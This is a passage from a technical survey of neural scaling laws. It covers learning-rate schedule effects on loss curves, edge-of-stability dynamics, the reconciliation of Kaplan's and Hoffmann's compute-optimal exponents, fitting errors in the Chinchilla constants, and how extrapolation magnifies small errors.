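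Cagnetta's result is stronger evidence than the others because the team measured both inputs separately and predicted how a whole family of curves would line up. But it covers two small collections of text. The exponents are also less settled than the theories require. Barkeshli's group found a size exponent of about 0.35 for two-layer transformers on web text with the standard method of scaling weights and learning rates, and about 0.50 with Yang's method, though the runs also differed in context length and batch size. If the scaling method caused the difference, no theory can derive the size exponent from the data alone. A harder test would be to predict the exponents for Barkeshli's series of increasingly realistic texts before measuring them.

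## Predicting the whole course of a training run

The loss curve derived from a spectrum describes training with exact gradients and very small steps, where the learning rate only sets how fast the model moves along the curve. In practice, training programs estimate each gradient from a small batch of examples, and the errors in these estimates randomly perturb the weights. A larger learning rate makes these perturbations larger, so changing the learning-rate schedule changes the shape of the loss curve as well as how fast the model moves along it.

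A scaling law for the final loss predicts only the loss at the end of a run, as in OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, and the prediction holds only for the kind of learning-rate schedule used in the runs it was fitted to. A developer may also want to know whether a run is on course after a third of its tokens, or whether a different schedule would give a lower final loss. Answering either question requires a formula for the whole loss curve.

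Most tests of such formulas use three schedules. A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate from its peak along half a cosine wave, usually to a tenth of the peak. A warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule raises the rate briefly at the start, holds it at the peak for most of the run, and lowers it quickly over roughly the last 10% to 20%. An "8-1-1" schedule holds the rate for the first 80% of the tokens, then divides it by about 3.2, and again at 90%, so it also ends at a tenth of the peak. Under WSD, the loss usually falls more slowly than under cosine for most of the run, then drops sharply and ends lower.

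### Adding noise to the linear model

*Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* explains the late drop by adding gradient noise to the linear model of the previous section. The derivation begins with a change of clock. It measures training time by the accumulated learning rate,

t = η₁ + η₂ + … + η_k

instead of the number of steps k. A thousand steps at a rate of 0.002 then count the same as two thousand at 0.001. With exact gradients and small steps, the loss depends only on this "intrinsic time", whatever the schedule.

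Next comes the noise. As before, the model splits into independent modes, and the gap between a mode's weight and its target closes at a rate set by the eigenvalue λ. Each noisy gradient also gives the weight a random kick. The expected squared gap at time t is

(starting gap)² × exp(−2λt) + the sum of all earlier kicks, each multiplied by exp(−2λ × its age)

A kick fades at the same rate as the original error because both are distances from the target weight. Kicks are stronger and fade sooner in modes with large eigenvalues.

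The strength of the noise depends on the current loss, since a model that predicts badly has larger and more variable gradients. The loss therefore appears on both sides of the equation. The paper solves the equation by repeated substitution, with each round adding the loss caused by the noise that the previous round's loss produces. If the learning rate is small enough, all the later rounds together add at most a fixed multiple of the first, so the first round is enough to describe the scaling.

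The result is

loss ≈ irreducible loss + size penalty + e(t) + ∫₀ᵗ K(t − z)·[e(z) + σ²]·γ(z) dz

with

e(t) = (1 + t)^(−q) and K(u) = (1 + u)^(−m)

The term e(t) is the part of the target that the model has not yet learned, and it falls with the same exponent q as in the noise-free derivation. The integral adds up the noise that training injected at each earlier moment z, in proportion to γ, the learning rate divided by the batch size. Part of this noise comes from sampling small batches and shrinks as e(z) shrinks. The rest comes from noise in the answers themselves, which has variance σ². K is the "forgetting kernel", the fraction of the noise's effect that remains after time u. If the eigenvalues fall as k^(−1.5), as in the earlier example, m is 4/3. The sign ≈ means the two sides stay within constant factors of each other.

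### Why lowering the learning rate helps late

With a constant learning rate, new noise eventually arrives as fast as old noise fades, and the noise term settles at a level proportional to γ. If the developer then cuts the rate so far that new noise is negligible, the old noise keeps fading, which produces the late drop. With m = 4/3, the share of old noise left after a further intrinsic time u is (1 + u)^(−1/3), which is one half at u = 7 and one third at u = 26.

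Cutting the learning rate also increases the number of steps needed to cover the same intrinsic time. At a learning rate of 0.01, an intrinsic time of 7 takes 700 steps, but at 0.001 it takes 7,000. If a developer lowers the rate too early, the model learns the remaining modes too slowly, and if the developer lowers it too far, old noise in the weights doesn't have time to fade.

Schedules differ in how well they handle this trade-off. A schedule that decays the learning rate exponentially over the whole of a 10,000-step run, to 1/10,000 of its peak, covers only about 11% of the intrinsic time of a constant schedule at the same peak. A WSD schedule that makes the same cut within the last fifth of the run covers about 82% and still leaves time to reduce the noise.

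A measured scaling exponent depends on the learning-rate schedule as well as on the data and the model. For the example spectrum (q = 0.2), if the model is large enough that its size is not a constraint and the best peak learning rate is used for each budget, training on ten times the data leaves 68% of the reducible loss under a constant schedule and 63% under WSD. With a fixed compute budget, the exponent is 0.107 under a constant schedule and 0.12 under WSD, the same value as in the noise-free derivation.

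*From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2026) extends this to a similar linear model in which the batch size can also vary. If m is above 1 and the ratio of batch size to learning rate grows as T^ϑ, where T is intrinsic time, the noise term falls with an exponent of ϑ or m, whichever is smaller. In the running example, any ϑ above 0.2 preserves the noise-free exponent, a ϑ of 0.1 halves it, and a ϑ of zero keeps the loss above its floor. Raising ϑ above m doesn't make the noise term fall any faster, because the kernel limits how fast noise from early in the run fades.

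Their work also identifies a new possible cause of power laws, the slow fading of noise. They built a problem in which the unlearned part of the target shrinks faster than any power of time. In simulations averaged over 20 runs, the loss first fell quickly and then settled onto a power law with exponent 3/4, which came entirely from the noise.

### Checking the formula against real runs

*Functional Scaling Laws* predicts the average loss over many runs, so it compares its formula with averages. One experiment ran stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches) 1,000 times on the linear model under cosine, WSD-like and cyclic schedules, and the formula closely followed the average loss throughout. The predicted curves also matched the averages in a wider set of experiments that varied both the spectrum and the difficulty of the task, with 128 modes, a batch size of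 one, 10,000 steps and 200 runs for each setting.

The theory derives the shapes of three contributions to the loss curve (learning, batch noise and answer noise), but only up to constant factors. The team therefore estimated the height of each contribution from the same averaged curve they were trying to match. With only three fitted constants, the formula is unlikely to match the curve from a cyclic schedule by accident, so the agreement is good evidence that it describes the linear model. The agreement is not evidence that the formula holds for networks that learn features.

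For language models, the team rewrote the formula with seven fitted constants. They trained two Llama-style models, with 400 million and one billion parameters, on 20 billion tokens each. For each model, they fitted the constants to the loss curve from an 8-1-1 schedule, leaving out the warm-up, and then predicted the curves for cosine and WSD. The predictions followed the measured losses closely at both sizes. Cosine was the harder test because it differs from 8-1-1 almost from the beginning.

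They also used the formula to search numerically for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss. The resulting schedule resembled WSD, but its learning rate ended far below a tenth of the peak. On a 400-million-parameter model, it beat cosine and several versions of WSD by about 0.01 nats. Because a search can exploit any error in the formula, training a model with the schedule it finds is a better test than fitting another loss curve. In the language-model experiments, though, theory suggested the formula's form, but all seven constants were fitted to a loss curve from the model in question.

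### Counting cuts instead of noise

Two other groups had already found formulas for whole loss curves by trial and error. *Functional Scaling Laws* restates both. In 2024, Howe Tissue and two co-authors proposed

loss = L₀ + A·S₁^(−κ) − C·S₂

where S₁ is the accumulated learning rate and S₂ adds up all past cuts in the rate. The benefit of a cut builds up gradually, at a speed set by a decay factor between about 0.99 and 0.999 per step. With 0.999, a cut has delivered 63% of its eventual benefit after 1,000 steps. The formula has four fitted constants in addition to the decay factor.

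Kairong Luo and colleagues replaced S₂ with a sum in which the benefit of each cut in the learning rate approaches its limit as a power law. Their "multi-power law" has seven constants. Integration by parts turns the functional scaling law, which uses an integral over noise, into almost exactly this law. The current learning rate equals the starting rate minus every cut since, so the current noise equals the noise at the starting rate minus the noise that each cut has prevented.

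That gives the fitted formula a plausible mechanism, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the theorists say Luo's formula inspired their study. Seven constants are also enough to fit most smooth loss curves, so these formulas should be judged by how well they predict loss on schedules not used in the fit.

### One curve for models of different sizes

Another approach is to test whether the loss curves of small and large models have the same shape. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters on two prediction tasks, one using small generated images turned into sequences of tokens and the other using chess games in written notation. They enlarged the models mainly by widening them, and used Greg Yang's recipe to scale the initial weights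 and learning rates.

To compare the curves, they first estimated how many tokens each model size needs for compute-optimal training. They then replaced the number of tokens with x, the fraction of that run completed, and the loss with

ℓ(x) = (loss at x − E) / (final loss − E)

where E is the irreducible loss, estimated from a scaling law fitted to the same family of models. Every normalised curve ends at 1 by construction. The surprise is that the rest of the curves nearly coincide too.

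The standard scaling law explains this when the learning rate is constant. At the compute-optimal point, the data penalty is always a/b times the size penalty, where a and b are the exponents for size and data. Partway through the run, the size penalty is unchanged and the data penalty is larger by a factor of x^(−b), so

ℓ(x) = [(a/b)·x^(−b) + 1] / [(a/b) + 1]

The result no longer depends on the number of parameters. With Hoffmann's exponents, for example, the reducible loss of a model of any size is 50% above its final value after a tenth of the run and 12% above it at the halfway point.

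Qiu and colleagues also measured how closely the curves match. For each x, they calculated the relative spread of the normalised curves across all sizes and random seeds, and compared it with the relative spread of the reducible loss when only the seed changes. With a constant learning rate, the two are about equal for most of the run, so most of the disagreement between large and small models is ordinary variation between seeds. When the schedule lowers the learning rate to zero, the normalised curves agree more closely than the losses of repeated runs at one size, for up to the last half of training, which the team calls "supercollapse".

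Different models can agree better than copies of the same model because each normalised curve is divided by its own run's final loss. A run that is 1% worse than average at x = 0.9 will probably finish about 1% worse too, so the division cancels the shared deviation. Only noise added between x and the end remains, and a small learning rate adds little of it. Qiu and colleagues derived that the remaining spread should grow as the square root of the current learning rate times the share of intrinsic time left, and the measurements roughly followed this rule across many schedules.

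Collapsed curves are normalised by the final loss, so they don't forecast that loss before training, though they could during training. If the shared curve is at 1.12 halfway through and a run's reducible loss there is 0.28 nats, the run should finish 0.28/1.12 = 0.25 nats above the floor. The collapse is an empirical regularity that relies on a fitted floor and a fitted rule for the length of each run. The derivation shows that the collapse follows from a power-law scaling law, but it assumes that law.

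Mistakes in scaling up break the collapse. One mistake is giving all widths the same learning rate instead of following Yang's recipe. In a test with simpler feed-forward networks, this separated the normalised curves even at sizes where the final losses were nearly identical. Another is training the larger models for too long. On chess, the best number of tokens grew as the number of parameters to the power 1.02. With a power of 1.2, a model eight times as large gets about 12 times the tokens instead of about 8. It makes most of its progress early, and its normalised curve drops below those of the smaller models. The final losses got only slightly worse, so checking for collapse can reveal a poor setting that comparing final losses would miss. Subtracting the wrong value of E also breaks the collapse, so a failure may come from a bad estimate of E rather than a bad training run.

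### Predicting other schedules with one constant

The argument from the standard law covers only constant learning rates. To explain why the curves also collapse under other schedules, Qiu and colleagues used a simpler model of noise than the functional scaling law. They assumed that the noise term adjusts almost at once to the current learning rate. Two runs of the same network at the same intrinsic time have then learned about equally much, and their losses differ only through noise:

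new loss ≈ reference loss + α × (difference in learning rate) × (gradient noise in the new run)

The reference run has a constant learning rate. The gradient noise is the total variance of the gradient estimates, with each direction rescaled as the optimiser rescales it. For a bowl-shaped loss surface, the theory gives a factor α of 1/4 if the formula also includes a smaller term for the change in gradient noise between the two runs. Qiu and colleagues left that term out and fitted α instead. A single value, 0.21, gave close predictions across schedules, model sizes and training lengths on the image task.

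A fitted value so near the theoretical one suggests that the mechanism is roughly right. But the formula, a derived correction with one fitted constant, needs the loss curve of a reference run and the gradient noise along the new run, neither of which a person planning a run has. It therefore explains a schedule's effect better than it forecasts it. In principle, someone could bring it closer to a forecast by measuring the ratio of gradient noise to reducible loss on a small model and using it for a large one, because that ratio depended on the schedule and the fraction of training completed, but hardly on model size.

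Qiu and colleagues note two puzzling results. For the feed-forward networks, adding the omitted term should have improved the predictions but sometimes made them worse. They also expected gradient noise in language-style tasks, where much of the loss is irreducible, to grow with the total loss, as it does in regression with noisy answers. The noise instead followed the reducible part of the loss. Luo's group had found a similar formula less accurate, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to its assumption that gradient noise is constant.

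### A test on models with 300 million parameters

Wang and colleagues tested how well these ideas transfer to a 300-million-parameter language model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent on 6.5 billion tokens of web text. Their formula keeps the integral over past noise but lets the batch size vary along with the learning rate. They fitted its seven constants to the loss curve from an 8-1-1 schedule, then used the same constants to predict the curve for a WSD schedule. The prediction tracked the measured loss.

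The fitted law passed this test, but the test is narrow because the two schedules differ only in the last fifth of training. The two runs share the first 5.2 billion tokens, during which the learning rate is constant. Both schedules then lower the rate to a tenth of its peak, in two jumps under 8-1-1 and along an exponential curve under WSD. Wang and colleagues also give the prediction errors for different values of m as multiples of the smallest error, so readers can tell which m works best but not how large an error to expect.

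Another of their experiments needed no fitted constants. According to the theory, the learning rate and batch size affect the loss only through intrinsic time and the ratio of batch size to learning rate. A developer should therefore get the same curve from ten small steps with a batch of 16 as from one step ten times as large with a batch of 160. Both use the same 160 pieces of text. Wang and colleagues trained matching pairs, lowering the learning rate in one run and raising the batch size in the other. The paired loss curves looked different when plotted against the number of steps but nearly coincided when plotted against intrinsic time. The theory predicted a priori that the two curves would be equal, but not where either would lie.

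The result also depends on the optimiser. With Muon, a newer optimiser that reshapes each update, the curves lined up only after the team replaced the learning rate with its square in both quantities. They found this rule by calibration, and their theory doesn't imply it.

In an experiment on a smaller model, with 30 million parameters, eleven runs started from the same checkpoint and lowered the learning rate at different speeds. At the same intrinsic time, the runs that lowered it fastest had the lowest loss, and the gains shrank as the cuts got faster, as the theory predicts. Covering the same intrinsic time with the fastest cuts takes about 80 times as many steps as with a constant rate, so the comparison isolates the effect of noise but doesn't offer a way to save compute. The experiment also used a single random seed.

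The formulas disagree about how quickly training forgets.

| Formula | Fitted constants | How the effect of past noise or past cuts develops |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue and co-authors | 4, plus a decay factor | Exponentially, per step |
| Luo and co-authors | 7 | As a power law in accumulated learning rate |
| *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, linear model | 3 | As a power law, with m from the spectrum |
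| *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, language models | 7 | As a power law, with a fitted exponent |
| Qiu and colleagues | 1, plus a reference run and measured gradient noise | Almost at once |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 | As a power law, with a fitted m near 1 |

Wang and colleagues fitted m separately on three collections of text and got 1.02, 0.95 and 1.00. At m = 1, forgetting is so slow that the noise from a constant learning rate keeps growing with the logarithm of time. This is hard to reconcile with the near-instant adjustment that Qiu and colleagues assume, yet both formulas fit their own experiments. The experiments differ in data, size and optimiser, and a limited run may be too short to show a slow tail. Wang and colleagues treat their value of m as a summary of the range they measured, not as a limiting law. A formula can therefore predict a held-out curve well even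 if its proposed mechanism is in doubt.

### Sharpness and the edge of stability

The derivations behind these formulas treat the curvature of the loss surface as fixed or slowly changing, but in real networks the curvature responds to the learning rate, η. The clearest case is full-batch training, where the sharpness rises to about 2/η. Simon and colleagues call this the edge of stability.

The number 2/η comes from a short calculation. Near a minimum, let x be the distance from the bottom along the most curved direction, and let S be the sharpness. The loss in that direction is ½Sx², its slope is Sx, and one step of gradient descent changes x to

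x − η·S·x = (1 − ηS)·x

With η = 0.01, the threshold 2/η is 200. If S is 150, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so the weights jump back and forth across the minimum while getting closer to it. If S is 210, each step multiplies x by −1.1, so the swings are almost seven times as large after 20 steps and, on a perfect bowl, would keep growing for ever.

A network's loss surface isn't a perfect bowl, because its sharpness varies from place to place. Let the weights swing by a distance x around a central point, in the sharpest direction u. The gradient they meet is approximately

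∇L + x·S·u + ½x²·∇S

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the centre and ∇S is the direction in which sharpness increases fastest. Over a full swing, x is positive about as often as negative, so the middle term averages to zero. The last term contains x², which is never negative, and it survives. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so on average the swings push the weights towards places with lower sharpness.

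This push holds the sharpness S near the threshold 2/η. When S climbs above 2/η, the swings grow and strengthen the push until S falls below 2/η. The swings then die down, the push weakens, and S can climb again. The calculation takes S's tendency to climb as an observed fact about how networks train and doesn't explain it.

The same averaging leads to a smooth path through the middle of the swings. In intrinsic time, its equation is

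dw/dt = −∇L − ½v·∇S

where v is the average of x². Nobody has to fit v. At the edge of stability, S must stay at 2/η, and for a single unstable direction that condition gives

v = −2(∇S · ∇L)/|∇S|²

The idea that the weights swing around a smoothly moving centre underlies the flow that Cohen and colleagues used in 2025 to reproduce the paths of several optimisers. It also explains why the loss looks jagged in such runs. If S is the sharpness, v the variance of the swings and η the learning rate, the loss of the swinging weights exceeds the loss at the centre by ½Sv on average, which equals v/η when S is 2/η.

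The level 2/η is an a priori prediction, since it depends only on the learning rate η, but it doesn't give the time at which the sharpness will reach that level. The smooth flow is a derived law for the whole path, with no constants fitted to the loss. But following it requires calculating the gradients of the network's loss and sharpness at every point on the path, so the prediction doesn't save the work of training. The flow also leaves out the noise from small batches, although cutting the learning rate reduces this noise as well as raising the ceiling on sharpness.

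## Whether predictions hold outside the conditions they were fitted to

Critics who say that loss formulas fail to generalise may mean that a formula fails for larger runs of the same recipe, for other settings of that recipe (such as a different warm-up or batch size), for other data or architectures, or for another kind of training, such as reinforcement learning. The best-known failure is a disagreement between two scaling laws for language models, which came mostly from differences in settings and in how quantities were counted, although it looked like a problem of scale.

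### The Kaplan–Hoffmann disagreement

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues found C^0.50. With a thousand times the compute, a developer following Kaplan's rule would train a model 155 times as large on 6.5 times as much text. One following Hoffmann's rule would multiply both by about 32. Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, so the mistake led developers to spend a lot of money training models that were too large for the amount of text used.

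Hoffmann's group suspected the learning-rate schedule, because Kaplan's group had not matched it to the length of each run. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs, using 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text. They first imitated Kaplan's set-up, then fixed one problem at a time. The imitation gave exponents of 0.86 and 0.84, near the 0.88 that Kaplan's group had found before a correction for batch size lowered it to 0.73.

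| Set-up | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan's set-up | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Last layer's compute included | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimiser tuned for each size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer of a language model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the compute count understates the total by about 10% for a large model and about 90% for the smallest ones. The warm-up, during which the learning rate climbs to its peak, lasted 1.57 billion tokens in Kaplan's set-up. For small models this was at least as long as the best training run, so they needed extra text to get past it. Kaplan's batches of half a million tokens also left small models with only a few hundred steps. All three problems distorted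 the results for small models most, which changed the slope of the fitted trend. Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run, as Hoffmann's group had recommended, hardly changed the exponent.

On OpenWebText2, the power law with the exponent of 0.86 explained 99.8% of the variation in its data points, the same share as the corrected one, so the quality of the fit did not reveal the error.

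Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, got most of the way to the same answer by calculation. They asked what Kaplan's group would have measured if Hoffmann's formula were true. Kaplan's group had left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers. From Hoffmann's list of models, Pearce and Song estimated that

total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

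where N is the count without embeddings. When N is a million, embeddings make up 83% of the total. They make up half at ten million and under 5% at a billion. Pearce and Song simulated loss curves for 20 models covering Kaplan's range of sizes and fitted a power law to them without counting the embeddings. The exponent came out at 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which estimate of Hoffmann's constants they used. They then trained five real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got 0.49 when they counted everything and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

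Pearce and Song attribute much of the gap to the parameter count, but in Porian's experiments correcting the count closed less than half of it. Both papers found that Hoffmann's explanation was wrong and that Kaplan's exponent described small models trained and measured in a particular way. The disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann is therefore poor evidence that loss becomes unpredictable at larger scales. However, a change of settings moved the exponent from 0.86 to 0.52, which is good evidence for the second version of the objection.

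### Errors in the fitting

Hoffmann's own formula also contained a mistake. The group had estimated the best split of compute in three ways, and the formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the other two methods and Chinchilla itself were near 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and three colleagues traced the conflict to the way the group had estimated the constants. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 runs from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. Their fit was

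L = 1.82 + 482/p^0.348 + 2085/d^0.366

which implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in agreement with the other two methods.

One of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed that the program fitting the constants had stopped too early, because the group had averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them. The group also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a run of 100 billion tokens. Stopping too early also explains the suspiciously narrow confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates model size to compute. Besiroglu and his colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's group probably had fewer than 500.

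The correction also matters to theorists, because a theory adjusted to match the old data exponent of 0.28 would have been fitted to a software error. The skill model of Michaud and colleagues narrowly missed that old value. With the new constants, it predicts 0.26 while the fit gives 0.37, a difference of about five standard errors. The new size and data exponents are equal within their errors, as the rival Domino model predicts.

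Some scaling laws are hard to check. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of published laws, lists several papers that report neither their curve-fitting method nor the starting values they used. According to Lourie and colleagues, the survey found many laws hard to reproduce and judged those based on models of 100 million parameters or fewer to be unreliable. A second survey, *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), warns that the choice of fitting method, error measure, starting values and validation can significantly change a study's conclusions.

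Hoffmann's practical advice has held up better than his group's constants. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) altered the parameter counts in four ways and refitted the law. The main results held under sizable changes, although additive or systematic errors could make the best ratio of tokens to parameters change with compute instead of staying constant. One reason the results hold up is that the loss hardly changes near the best split between parameters and tokens. By Besiroglu's formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla, trained on twice as many tokens, would have a loss only 0.005 nats higher. This flatness also makes the exact optimum hard to measure.

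### Scaling laws from very small models

If scaling laws fitted to small models are unreliable, most researchers can't study scaling. When data grows in step with model size, compute grows as the square of the number of parameters, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million. Lourie and colleagues argue that small models do follow scaling laws, but that researchers rarely tune them well enough to see it.

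They trained Llama-style transformers on educational web text. They used models of about 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters to fit the law, used models of 67 and 134 million to help choose their methods, and kept models of 268 million for the final test. They tried random combinations of seven settings, including learning rate, batch size and weight decay, with more than 800 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes, 128 at each of the next two and 64 at the largest. They then fitted the standard formula to the lowest loss for each model size and number of tokens.

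With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the points were still too scattered for a reliable estimate. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Other improvements made the law more precise once it was visible. Tuning separately for each number of tokens halved the squared error on the test size, and lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut the squared error by 98%. With the main method, the typical error at 268 million parameters was about 0.0045 bits per character.

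Small models need more tuning because a smaller share of settings works well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. At 134 million, 28.1% did. A researcher who tries four combinations therefore has a 72% chance of missing that range with the smaller model, but only 27% with the larger one. Besides scattering the points, poor tuning raises the measured loss of small models more than that of large ones, which makes the fitted curve too steep.

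Near the best settings, the loss rises roughly like a bowl, but only in some directions. Lourie and colleagues call the number of directions that matter the effective number of hyperparameters, γ, and found that it drops towards one as models grow. If random differences between runs are negligible, the gap between the best loss found in M tries and the best achievable loss shrinks as

M^(−2/γ)

If a gap takes 100 tries with γ = 2, then by their calculation it takes about 14 with γ = 1 and 858 with γ = 3.

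They also compared six ways of counting parameters and got a reasonable law from each. This is compatible with Pearce and Song's result, which concerns a different prediction. Changing the count changes the size assigned to each model but not its loss, so a refitted formula can still predict losses accurately. The exponent for the best model size changes because size is now measured differently.

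These experiments are evidence against the claim that scaling laws don't exist for small models. They are weaker evidence of how far such laws extend, because the test model had only eight times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit (about 64 times the compute), and all the models used the same data and training recipe.

### How extrapolation magnifies small errors

Lourie and colleagues themselves advise against choosing a design by comparing extrapolated losses. They independently estimated the same law several times, each time from 128 runs at the four smallest sizes. The estimates agreed near the data but diverged further from it, mainly because their values for the irreducible loss differed widely.

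Even with a known irreducible loss, extrapolation magnifies errors. On logarithmic axes a pure power law is a straight line, and the prediction from a least-squares fit is a weighted sum of the measurements. With K sizes at positions u₁ to u_K on the logarithmic axis, the weight on measurement j is

1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S

where u* is the target, ū is the average position and S is the sum of the squared distances from ū. For four sizes, each double the last, and a target three doublings beyond the largest, the weights are −1.1, −0.2, 0.7 and 1.6. If the largest model's reducible loss is 1% too high, the forecast is about 1.6% too high. If the smallest model's is 1% too high, because nobody tuned it properly, the forecast is 1.1% too low. The weights grow with the distance to the target.

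Small differences in the exponent have the same effect. Suppose two designs start with equal reducible loss, which falls with compute as C^(−0.15) for the first and C^(−0.17) for the second. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the first has 35.5% of its reducible loss left and the second has 30.9%, which is 13% lower. The first would need about 2.5 times more compute to catch up. Even if the first design's reducible loss starts 5% lower, the second overtakes it after a 13-fold increase in compute. A developer comparing designs therefore has to know the exponents to better than 0.02. Hoffmann's original constants give a compute exponent of 0.155 and Besiroglu's give 0.178, a gap of 0.023, although both were fitted to largely the same runs.

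The irreducible loss adds more uncertainty because it can trade off against the exponent. Consider two formulas, with x measuring compute:

1.7 + x^(−0.15) and 1.8 + 0.9·x^(−0.175)

The two formulas differ by at most 0.007 nats between x = 1 and x = 100, so one could not tell them apart from a few noisy runs. At x = 100,000 they differ by 0.04 nats. The first formula predicts the same loss as the second with about a quarter of the compute.

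Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured this ambiguity in four published sets of runs, including those for Llama 3. They fitted each set by the usual method, then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute, the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss, depending on the set. Part of this spread came from poor fitting, because the usual method's error was 2% to 180% above the best possible. But better fitting can't remove all of it. On artificial data, two fits with errors within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

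These factors correspond to small errors in the loss, because the curve is nearly flat at that much compute. If Besiroglu's formula held at 300 times Chinchilla's compute, a 14-fold difference in compute would change the loss by only about 0.02 nats. A forecast can therefore be very close in nats and still be useless for deciding which of two designs uses compute better.

Long-range forecasts of the loss sometimes succeed. Delphi is a set of 88 language-model runs by Held and the Marin Community that all use one recipe. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts for its seven largest runs, the biggest of which used 333 times the compute of the largest run used in the fit. The Delphi team's earlier forecast was off by 0.018 nats on average, while a plain fit of the standard formula was off by 0.149. A machine-learning model that corrected the standard formula reduced the average error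 to 0.009, though its error on the largest run was 0.032. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) used Delphi models to predict the loss on worked solutions to school mathematics problems, and found that the forecasts became inaccurate when enough of the larger models were left out of the fit.

The best result comes from *Predict before you train* (2026), in which physicists fitted a law for models of particle collisions, using 136 combinations of model size and compute and tuning the learning rate for each. They then trained five larger models, with up to 113 times the compute of any run in the fit. The average error was 0.26% and the largest 0.66%. Together with Delphi, this suggests that extrapolation by a factor of a few hundred can work with a fixed recipe and careful tuning.

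Extrapolation also depends on which runs are used for the fit. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, size and data grow together, and it is hard to separate the size penalty from the data penalty. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) argues for covering a range of ratios. *Skaling* (2026) compares the standard formula with one that couples the two penalties, as Kaplan's did. When both formulas were fitted to a full grid of runs, their errors on the most distant test runs were 2.5% and 2.3%. With an L-shaped selection from the same grid, the standard formula's error rose to 9.8%, while the coupled formula's was 1.6%.

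### New architectures and new data

Hestness and colleagues found that changing the architecture often alters only the constants in the fitted curve. Even so, researchers may be unable to tell from small models which of two architectures will perform better at large scale.

Lourie and colleagues show this with the choice of where to normalise in a transformer, which took the field years to settle. Normalisation steps keep signals at a steady size. The original design normalises after adding each layer's correction to the running signal (post-norm), while most current models normalise before the layer (pre-norm). Lourie and colleagues fitted laws for both designs at 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. Pre-norm was better throughout this range. The fitted laws implied that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at some larger size when each design was given its own irreducible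 loss, but that pre-norm would stay ahead when the two shared one.

One reason to prefer the shared value is that the irreducible loss in principle depends only on the text, so it should be the same for both architectures. But nobody knows whether a real architecture would approach that loss, and a fitted E can absorb other errors in the formula. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it did better near the data, where the laws are most reliable, and because post-norm was harder to tune.

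Changing the data can change the exponents themselves. For models trained on computer code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted 117 runs and found

L = 0.22 + 534/p^0.485 + 76/d^0.298

Under this law for code, the best model for ten times the compute is 2.4 times as large and trained on 4.2 times as many tokens. Under Besiroglu's law for ordinary text, model size and tokens should each grow by a factor of a little over 3. A developer who applied the text law to code would therefore make the model too large as the budget grew. The text law's prediction of how fast the reducible loss falls with compute does carry over to code, because the exponents are almost the same, at 0.178 for text and 0.185 for code.

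The same 117 runs also provide little evidence about the irreducible loss for code. A more complicated formula fitted them slightly better, with an average error of 0.82% instead of 1.03%, but it implies an irreducible loss of zero. That is implausible, since programmers can choose different names for the same variable and no predictor could always guess them.

The best split of compute between model size and training tokens may also depend on data quality. *Chinchilla Scaling* cites a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues, who found that higher-quality text favours larger models and fewer tokens per parameter. A law fitted before a developer cleans the data may therefore give the wrong split afterwards. The training method may matter too, as the size exponents from Barkeshli's group suggested. An exponent is specific to a combination of data, architecture and training method, so a forecaster who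 changes any of them needs new runs to check it.

### Breaks in power laws

The slope of a scaling law can also change within one recipe. Some apparent changes come from using the wrong formula. If the loss is a floor plus a reducible part that falls as C^(−g), its slope on logarithmic axes is

−g × (reducible loss)/(total loss)

On a log-log plot of total loss against compute, C, the curve flattens as the loss approaches its floor, even though g, the exponent for the reducible loss (the part above the floor), is constant. Kaplan's group fitted a formula without a floor and found that the loss fell as C^(−0.057). Pearce and Song give 0.178 as the exponent for the reducible loss in Hoffmann's study. With that exponent, the total loss falls at about Kaplan's rate where the reducible loss is about a third of the total. At Chinchilla's size, the reducible loss is 8% of the total by Besiroglu's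 formula, and the slope is about 0.014. Pearce and Song conclude that Kaplan's omission of a floor, use of small models and exclusion of embedding parameters together explain most of the difference between the two studies.

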